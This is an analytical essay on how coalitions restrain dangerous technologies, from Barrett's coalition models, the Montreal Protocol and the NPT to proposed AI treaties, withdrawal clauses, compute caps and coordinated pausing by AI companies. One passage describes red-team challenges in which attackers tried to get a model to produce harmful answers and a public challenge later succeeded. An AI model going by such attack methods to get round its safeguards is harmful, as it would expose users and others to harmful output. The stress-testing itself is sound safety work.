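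The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the main limits. The United States nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran now faced the penalty for cheating even though it was complying, and a year later it began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it started enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany could have triggered snapback at any point but waited six years, hoping to save the deal. Members often hold back when punishing a breach would mean giving up what remains of the agreement.

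On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach again, this time of its duty to account for nuclear material. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex near Isfahan. Israel said Iran was close to a bomb, but American intelligence agencies had reported in March that it was not building one. Bas and Coe's mistaken wars arise from this kind of uncertainty.

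The strikes badly damaged all three sites and left the IAEA much less able to monitor the programme. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The three European governments finally triggered snapback in August, and UN sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. In November 2025, five months after the strikes, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify how much of the uranium remained or where it was.

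## What can a coalition do about those who stay outside?

A state that never joins an agreement is not bound by it, so it can build the technology and still enjoy some of the safety that the members' restraint provides. This free-riding can keep a coalition small even when every state would gain from a large one. A coalition can pay outsiders to join or penalise them for staying out. Some writers on AI argue that it may also attack an outsider's project if it endangers everyone.

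### Why coalitions stay small

The standard theory comes from the economist Scott Barrett, beginning with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since no higher authority can enforce a treaty between states, he looks for *self-enforcing* agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He writes about pollution, but the reasoning applies to any restraint that benefits everyone.

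Suppose there are ten states. Each state that restrains itself loses 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a gain of 1. No state will restrain itself alone, because it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

The members of a coalition decide together. One member's restraint brings a group of *m* members a total benefit of *m*, but that member gives up 2.5, so the group restrains itself only if it has at least three members.

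| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 6 | No |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 | No |

A coalition of three holds together because it would collapse if anyone left. The remaining two would lose 0.5 each by continuing their restrictions, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. In a larger coalition, the others would continue, so a state that left would save 2.5 and lose only 1. A fourth state has no reason to join the three, since it gets 3 outside and would get 1.5 inside. The ten states gain a total of 22.5 out of a possible 75, with most of it going to the outsiders.

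The members could threaten to resume racing if anyone left. The tenth state would stay if it believed this, because leaving would take it from 7.5 to nothing. But the other nine would each give up 6.5 by carrying out the threat. Barrett makes this objection in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* to the claim that patient states can sustain any agreement through repeated play. He points out that states can renegotiate, and that with three or more players they may prefer a new deal to a punishment that hurts them all.

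Larger gains from restraint can make the problem worse. If each act of restraint gave every state 2 instead of 1, joint restraint would be worth 17.5 to each state, but the stable coalition would shrink to two. If the benefit stayed at 1 and the cost rose to 9.5, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett proved a general version of this result in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), in which some 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only if they have little to gain from it.

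Real treaties are often much larger than the theory predicts. Harstad reports in the lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental agreements have 25 members on average. Barrett's explanation is that a treaty can attract every country by requiring little of its members, so the free-riding happens within the treaty.

Harstad's more hopeful model has a treaty that limits pollution but leaves each member to decide how much to invest in clean technology. If a state stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Members invest less under a short agreement, because whoever has the most clean technology will have to make the deepest cuts after the next talks. The lower investment hurts the absent state too, which gives it a reason to join at once. This mechanism could support a large coalition, but only if the members can safely wait,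 which they could not do if the outsider were close to building something irreversible.

### Penalties and payments

In the example, a state gains 1.5 by leaving a coalition of ten. A penalty of more than 1.5 on outsiders removes that gain and makes full membership stable.

The penalty for staying outside may depend on how many states have already joined. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.25. Three members can impose a penalty of only 0.75, so nobody else joins. Seven can impose 1.75, which is enough to bring in the remaining three. The coalition can therefore settle at either three or ten members, depending on what states expect each other to do.

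In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997), Barrett proposes combining sanctions with a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined. In the example, the minimum would be seven states. A state could then ratify early without risking being bound while few others are. If the threat of sanctions works, every state joins and none has to restrict trade.

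The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to this in practice. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, twenty-four countries negotiated it, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) gives much of the credit to a ban on trade with non-members in the restricted chemicals and in products that contain them. The negotiators had also intended the ban to cover products made using the chemicals, but experts found this impracticable, and it proved unnecessary. The threat to cut off trade was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem economists call *leakage*. By 2008 the members had never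 needed to impose the ban.

Penalties alone can force a state into an agreement that makes it worse off. Suppose one of the ten states cares less about the danger and gains only 0.2 from each act of restraint. With everyone restrained, it gains 2 but loses 2.5 from its own restraint, which leaves it 0.5 worse off than with no agreement. A large enough penalty would still make it join. But its restraint is worth 9 in total to the other nine, so they could pay it more than 0.5 and leave every state better off.

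The Montreal Protocol added payments of this kind in 1990. Rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers poorer members' costs of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also got easier limits at first, though they had to meet the same final limits. Barrett argues that the payments made the threat of sanctions fair, since a country that stayed out could no longer say it was too poor to comply.

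The trade threat also helped to keep members in line. When Russia threatened not to comply, the others implied that they would restrict trade with it, and this worked. Barrett concludes more generally that a treaty that can deter states from leaving can also deter breaches without further measures, because a member can gain no more from a breach than it would gain as an outsider. This holds only for breaches that the others can see. A member may gain more by breaching the treaty secretly than by leaving openly, because it keeps the benefits of membership.

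However, ozone was an unusually easy case. CFCs had reasonable substitutes, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell them. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the cause and that some influential states had reason to act even if no others did. Those states gained more from restraint than they lost, unlike the ten states in the example. The trade ban and the fund extended an agreement that its leading members already wanted. Such measures might achieve less for a technology that the leading states are reluctant to give up.

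### Climate clubs

William Nordhaus, another economist, turned this approach into a general model, the *climate club*. As *Earth stewardship* describes it, members give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get, and any country can join by adopting climate-friendly policies. Nordhaus proposed penalizing outsiders with a uniform tariff on everything they sell to members.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, had no penalty for countries that stayed out. The United States did not join, and China and India joined only because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions. Members could have taxed imports according to the emissions from making them, but Barrett points out that two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions. A uniform tariff avoids the need to calculate each product's emissions, but it also applies to goods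 unrelated to the problem, so outsiders may see it as coercion.

A coalition can impose trade sanctions on outsiders, but they may retaliate with sanctions of their own. Hagen and Schneider (2021) modelled this exchange and found that it made membership of small coalitions less attractive. Sanctions encouraged states to join only when the coalition was large, and even then the damage to trade could outweigh the environmental gains. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) used another model and found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much countries differed. Sanctions therefore look more useful for completing a coalition than for starting one.

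A penalty encourages restraint only if the outsider can escape it by joining. This matters for the "coalition of democracies" that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in June 2026. Its members would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and restrict access for adversaries, according to Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Amodei hopes participation will eventually be universal, but until then an adversary would face the restrictions whether or not it held back. The restrictions might slow its work, but they would not reward it for stopping.

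### An unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, places different limits on its 191 members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them. The other members promise never to acquire any and submit to inspection. In return, they can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for achieving it.

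India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India has long objected that the treaty divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 began restricting nuclear exports to countries that had not opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. But in 2008 the group exempted India, which had tested again in 1998 and still refused to join the treaty. The United States pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner more than it wanted to penalise an outsider. This weakened the penalty, since other states could see that an outsider might become important enough to escape it.

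The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules do discriminate against states without nuclear weapons, but whether the bargain is unfair depends on what those states get from it. A state without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and the treaty gives it some assurance of that. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty helped hold the number down, but so did alliances and the cost of a nuclear programme.

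*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) treats the NPT as collusion among powerful states, much as established firms might cooperate to keep new competitors out of a market. The history supports this view in one important respect, since the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967, in the middle of the Cold War. But an agreement that serves powerful states can also be worth having for many weaker ones. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any, had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958.

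Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third consecutive failure. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the final deadlock to a sentence in the draft under which Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not submit the text for adoption.

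By then the nuclear powers had already removed most of what the others wanted. Although they quarrelled in public, the five worked together to delete specific commitments that would have bound them, Flatoff and Kimball report. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions from the first draft included:

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
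- a successor to New START
- a policy of no first use
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

The other members did win one dispute. A large majority blocked an American attempt to delete support for the test ban treaty.

Commentators disagree about what caused the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, Iran, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. The Iran issue explains why this draft failed, but adopting it would have changed little because of the five powers' conduct. That conduct also supports Coe and Vaynman's account better than the Iran issue does, since rivals who agreed on almost nothing else cooperated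 to protect their shared privilege.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's legal obligations still stand. She also warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own. An unequal coalition can last a long time if its weaker members value each other's restraint, but the inequality gives them a lasting grievance and a defensible reason to leave.

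### The argument for force

In the ten-state example, each of the other states loses 1 when an outsider keeps building, but they might lose everything if the outsider is building superintelligence. In a post on its draft AI treaty, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a single reckless outsider could cancel out the benefit of every member's caution.

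According to the team, countries outside the coalition could do damage well before they built a superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them. Researchers could move to these countries, taking scarce expertise with them, and members could secretly send forbidden work there. Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needed. Outside firms, free of safety costs, could undercut firms in the coalition, and firms would then lobby their governments to leave or stay out. Some of these effects are leakage, the movement of restricted activity to non-members, which helped make the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members credible.

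The MIRI team would begin with incentives. New members could use the coalition's computers for beneficial work, and poorer ones would get technical help and have some of their costs covered. The coalition would restrict outsiders' access to chips and ban imports of their AI services. If any state, member or not, still seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, it could destroy that state's project.

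Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the use of force in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its makers, so a government that understood this would have no reason to build one and good reason to help stop others. If a government did not understand, the great powers could still deter it by making clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their survival. If it went ahead anyway, the great powers could justifiably use limited military force in self-defence, and could accept a war if the other side escalated. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

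The outsider they have in mind is mistaken about the danger, unlike a free-rider, who understands it but leaves restraint to others. They imagine a government that sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Under the payoffs in the LessWrong model described earlier, such a government would stop only if it thought catastrophe was at least 19 times as bad as winning was good. Small trade benefits are unlikely to change its mind, so the argument soon turns from inducements to force.

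### Consent, error and escalation

An outsider can object that it never agreed to the limit, and treaty law supports this objection. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Even for much milder measures, Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it if it refuses. When Britain brought climate change to the Security Council in 2007, many countries without a seat there were angry that a few states might decide the matter. Ryan argues that those who have to obey rules on AI should have had some part in writing them.

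A state outside the coalition has not consented to its rules, but the people endangered by that state's project have not consented to the project either. If a state's reactor were about to poison its neighbours, few people would think the neighbours had to allow it because the state had not signed a safety treaty. This argument is persuasive if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but it justifies only what is necessary to stop the dangerous project, not dictating the outsider's other policies. The argument is stronger if the coalition has first offered the outsider membership on fair terms, including a say in the rules and help with the costs.

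However, the coalition could mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project or overestimate how dangerous a real project is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, that a strike has an even chance of stopping a dangerous project, and that the strike's expected harm, including the risk of war, is 20 units. If real projects are 95% likely to end in catastrophe, striking one prevents 475 units of expected harm. A coalition that reasoned this way would attack a suspected project even if there was only one chance in 23 that it was real.

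If real projects are only 5% likely to end in catastrophe, a strike on one prevents an expected loss of 25, and the coalition needs to be more than 80% sure that a project is real. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for force therefore depends on their near-certainty about the danger, which many AI researchers do not share. Even if they are right, a coalition that followed this calculation would attack many innocent sites, so it would need a separate standard of proof.

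The MIRI team's proposal offers some protection against error, because the coalition would escalate gradually and could combine intelligence with whistleblower reports. An outsider could also invite inspectors to clear its name. But it has accepted no duty to do so, and Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s showed that a government may refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to weapons.

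Force may also start the disaster it is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the risk of miscalculation and want the coalition to state clearly in advance when it would use force. Such warnings help if the outsider believes them and can back down, but they also commit the coalition to act, even against an outsider with nuclear weapons. In the first example, if those weapons raised the expected harm from a strike from 20 to 200, the coalition would need to be at least 42% sure that the project was real. The MIRI team concedes that partial membership could raise the odds of war, and adds that members who doubted they could stop an outsider might abandon the agreement and join the race.

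One reply is that a coalition including both the United States and China would face only weaker outsiders, few of which could fight back or make advanced chips. This makes escalation less likely, but the coalition could then use force only against states too weak to resist, an inequality like that of the NPT. A state that fears attack would also have a reason to acquire nuclear weapons first.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They say the world has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for eighty years, and that a similar delay might be enough for superintelligence. But the number of nuclear-armed states rose from one to nine in that time. North Korea, the MIRI team's example of how the world can respond to a violator, kept its weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has survived these failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would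 not survive even one with superintelligence.

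## How do members leave, and when are the limits lifted?

Most treaties let members leave through a withdrawal clause, which sets out the procedure and the notice required. Negotiators face a trade-off when they write this clause. States join more readily if leaving is easy, but they can rely less on one another. Making it harder to leave strengthens the commitment, but a cautious government may then refuse to sign.

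Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 20 to a state if no new threat appears. There is a 10% chance that one will appear, and the state then loses more the longer it must keep to the limit. If members can leave, there is also a 50% chance that a partner will do so to gain an advantage, which hurts the state less if it has had time to prepare.

| Exit rule | Loss if a threat appears | Loss if a partner leaves | Value of joining |
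|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 200 | – | 18 − 20 = −2 |
| Short notice | 50 | 30 | 18 − 5 − 15 = −2 |
| Long notice | 80 | 10 | 18 − 8 − 5 = 5 |

In this case, the state joins only if members can leave but must give long notice. If the threat were bigger or its partners more trustworthy, short notice would be better.

Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, likens an exit clause to an insurance policy. The clause brings in states that would otherwise stay out, and a government that can leave openly has less reason to stay and cheat. But members who expect a partner to leave also have less reason to spend money on complying. Treaties differ widely in how easily members can leave. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which a member can leave at any time, with the Energy Charter Treaty, which continues to have effect for 20 years after a member leaves.

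*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations' treaty series. According to Helfer, 60% had an exit clause, usually with six or twelve months' notice. More than half of the security agreements had no such clause. Most of the agreements sampled were between two states, where one party's departure ends the arrangement, so the sample is an imperfect guide to large coalitions. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70% of agreements in a later sample.

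Koremenos also found longer notice periods in treaties whose members are tempted to cheat, according to *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019). This makes sense because a state that leaves to race for the technology gains most while the other members are still holding back. If the notice period is as long as the others need to respond, the departing state gets no head start.

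Several important arms treaties have short notice periods for withdrawal. The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START all set three months, and the ABM Treaty set six. Governments probably resist a long wait when they think their survival may be at stake. The Washington Naval Treaty, however, required two years' notice, and one member's notice ended the treaty for all five.

### What the law allows

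Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other members consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

The words "nature of the treaty" were a compromise. Helfer recounts that an earlier draft by Humphrey Waldock listed the types of treaty that states could and could not leave, and put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The other drafters disagreed over the list and dropped it. If a treaty limiting AI omitted an exit clause, its members would therefore be left to argue about whether they could leave.

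Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify as such a change. That seems doubtful, because almost everyone who proposes such an agreement discusses this danger, so the members could hardly claim they had not foreseen it.

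Most exit clauses let a state leave without giving reasons, but arms control treaties usually require some. Article X of the NPT, reproduced in ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, allows a member to withdraw if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

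A departing state remains bound until its notice period ends, and it stays responsible afterwards for any breach it committed as a member. Withdrawal is uncommon but a normal part of treaty practice. Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements he examined.

### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. After inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave, citing this demand and an American military exercise with South Korea. After talks with the United States, it suspended its notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

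That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and argued that it had only one day of its 1993 notice left.

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one and resuming it ten years later. Many governments therefore considered the withdrawal invalid. But if the announcement counted as a fresh notice, North Korea had left the treaty by 10 April 2003 anyway. The Security Council discussed the matter that month and took no action. It demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

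The NPT's members have never ruled on whether North Korea left. Finke notes that the United States regards it as in breach, and the usual count of 191 members still includes it. The dispute has had far more effect on what others may accuse North Korea of than on what it could build. The three months' notice was useful in 1993, when the United States used the time to bargain. By 2003 the deal had already broken down, and the other members had no agreed response ready.

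In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, but the treaty has no exit clause and UN officials refused to accept the withdrawal. Helfer reports that North Korea submitted its overdue report to the treaty's committee in 2000 and took part in the examination that followed. The case shows that a treaty without an exit clause can keep a state in when compliance means filing a report, but it is much weaker evidence that such a treaty could keep in a state that wants nuclear weapons.

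### Landmines on Russia's border

The 1997 landmine ban forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined, and it has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its invasion in 2022. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, jointly recommended leaving the ban because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland, which also borders Russia, announced the same intention two weeks later.

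A departing member must explain its reasons in full and give six months' notice. All five parliaments voted to leave by large majorities, and the governments followed the procedure:

| | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| **Finland** | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| **Poland** | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

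Finland had destroyed more than a million land mines by 2015 to comply with the treaty banning them. Leaving the treaty restored its right to have mines, but it had to plan new production to replace those it had destroyed. The more thoroughly a member has disarmed, the less a right to leave protects it in an emergency.

The ban also keeps a member bound if it is in an armed conflict when its six months end, and its withdrawal takes effect only after the fighting is over. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave this way. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for, and several members objected. The rule is meant to keep mines out of wars, but it also encourages members at peace to leave early, because a government that expects an attack has to complete its withdrawal before the attack comes.

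Threat alone doesn't explain which members left, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed. About 160 members remained after the five left, though few of them face an enemy that uses mines on this scale.

Both North Korea and the five European states said that a hostile power had endangered them. The European governments could point to a nearby invasion, and they kept to the limit until their notice periods ended. North Korea faced real American hostility, but it was also evading inspectors who had found a probable breach. Under a withdrawal clause, the departing state judges its own reasons, so both cases are treated alike. Members can learn more from what a departing state does during its notice period, especially whether it still admits inspectors, than from the reasons it gives.

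### When should a limit be relaxed?

Members may also want to loosen a limit because it has achieved its purpose. Finke calls an agreed condition for doing so a relaxation condition. None of the eight arms control and environmental arrangements he surveys specifies when success would end its limits. He imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to cap training compute while some weaker outsiders do not. Members could raise the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement.

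He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when the risks have really been dealt with, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** whether all members can tell that it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a member keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

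Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His ratings are his own qualitative judgements:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No condition** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Fixed term** | Low | High | Medium | High |
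| **Withdrawal for extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A joint global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Conditions set later** | – | – | High | Medium |

A limit with no end condition stays until every member agrees to lift it. A fixed term is simple, and Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds that states use one more often when the future is uncertain. But the term ends whether or not AI has become safer, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can prepare to race in the meantime.

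As a criterion for lifting the limits, progress in preparedness scores highest on accuracy. It covers technical safety and society's ability to cope with AI. Members could leave the judgement to a council of experts, who might estimate the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the risks differently, or be more or less cautious than the council, and resent being overruled.

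Lifting the limits based on measured progress would give the experts less discretion. Members could require mathematical proof that a system meets certain safety requirements, or an AI model whose outputs people can fully explain from the concepts it uses internally. They could also require a system to withstand deliberate attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get such answers on ten tasks, and none of them succeeded on all ten. In a later challenge open to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Members who relied on the first result could have verified it easily, but they would have wrongly concluded that the system could withstand such attacks.

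Finke recommends combining several of these conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on these conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke's model is the ozone regime, which began in 1985 with a commitment to research and added binding limits two years later. The proposed agreement would instead start with limits and settle the rules for lifting them later.

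The plan depends heavily on what happens if the members fail to agree. Finke's text implies that the agreement would then expire. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 votes. If each member had a 95% chance of supporting an extension, independently of the others, all 33 would support it only 18% of the time. If the limit instead stayed until all 33 agreed to lift it, lifting it would be just as hard. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide. If only two had to agree, the chance would be 90%, but the other 31 would have to accept having less say.

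A fixed cap on compute can also loosen without a vote, because better methods achieve more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year, then after five years the cap would allow systems that would have needed 32 times as much compute when it was set. To hold capability steady, members would have to keep lowering the cap.

### Is four months the right notice?

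Finke derives the notice period from the threat that would most plausibly make a member leave. In that scenario, an outsider that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free of the limit before the data centre opens. Finke cites Epoch AI figures of about four months for the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far and twelve months for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale. He chooses four months, which is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's 86 agreements.

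A member that leaves in response to an outsider's project is free in time only if discovering the project, deciding to leave and waiting out the notice period take no longer than the project itself. If the notice period and the project both last four months, the member has to discover the project and give notice as soon as it begins. The states that left the landmine ban took three to five months from announcing their intention to giving notice. At that speed, a member with a four-month notice period would be free after seven to nine months, which is soon enough if the project takes twelve months but far too late if it takes four. Some governments can act faster. President Bush, for example, took the United States out of the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress.

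Being late might not matter much, though. Once its data centre opened, the outsider could do only what members had been allowed to do all along, and it would probably have less experience. It would need more chips to go further. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably track chip sales, but if they could, they would also have warning before construction began. Both points suggest that the notice could safely be longer.

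The remaining members also benefit from a longer notice period, because they need time to respond if one of them leaves to race. Members that still have large data centres for running existing models could switch them to training fairly quickly, so four months would probably be enough. But if the agreement had made them close those data centres, they would have to build new ones, which takes about as long as the outsider's project. The notice period would then have to be at least *b* to protect members from each other and no more than *b* − *t* to protect them from the outsider, which is impossible. A coalition that makes its members close these data centres would do better to let them raise the cap together when an outsider gets close, so that none of them has to leave. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

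### Limits that outlast their reason

A limit can also outlast the danger because someone benefits from it. Finke warns that an actor might work to keep the agreement in force even when AI could be developed safely. If the members agreed to relax the limit after a period without AI-related incidents, such an actor could cause incidents to prevent this. If relaxing the limit instead required a joint global project that included a particular country, that country could keep everyone under the limit by refusing to take part.

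The companies and countries that were ahead when a cap on training began might have such motives, because the cap makes it harder for newcomers to overtake them. The organisation that proposes the relaxation conditions might have them too, because its staff and budget would depend on the agreement. It should therefore not be the only body that decides whether the conditions have been met.

A fixed term gives members who lose from the limit some bargaining power, since the others need their consent to renew it. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, as the five recognised nuclear powers had wanted. In return, states without nuclear weapons got promises that included a stronger review process and further efforts towards disarmament, but they gave up the chance to refuse a renewal if those promises were not kept. A member that now thinks the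 five have kept their privilege too long can object at the next review conference, or claim extraordinary events and leave.

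## Can competing AI companies bind one another?

A company that limits itself through its own policy can drop the limit whenever it likes, without the notice or reasons that a treaty might require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

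A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals, who build the technology anyway. But if every company adopted Anthropic's new condition, only one that was well ahead would ever pause, so none would pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to hurry their safety work. Anthropic had also made no promise to its rivals, so they had no grounds to object when it changed its policy.

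### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett (2023) designed a joint alternative in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
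5. They resume the paused work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, and a newly discovered danger takes three months to fix. If A pauses alone, it ends up a month behind. If both pause, A keeps its lead, so it has less reason to hide a failed test. But A still loses three months of sales from the new model, and B has to stop work because of a danger in A's product. Either company could also avoid a pause by testing carelessly.

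Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure enforces the pause. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models, which would make careless testing harder. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and pauses, so it also covers companies unwilling to take part. They consider the scheme promising but warn that developers might violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

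### The letter and the essay

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies seemed close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem, that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

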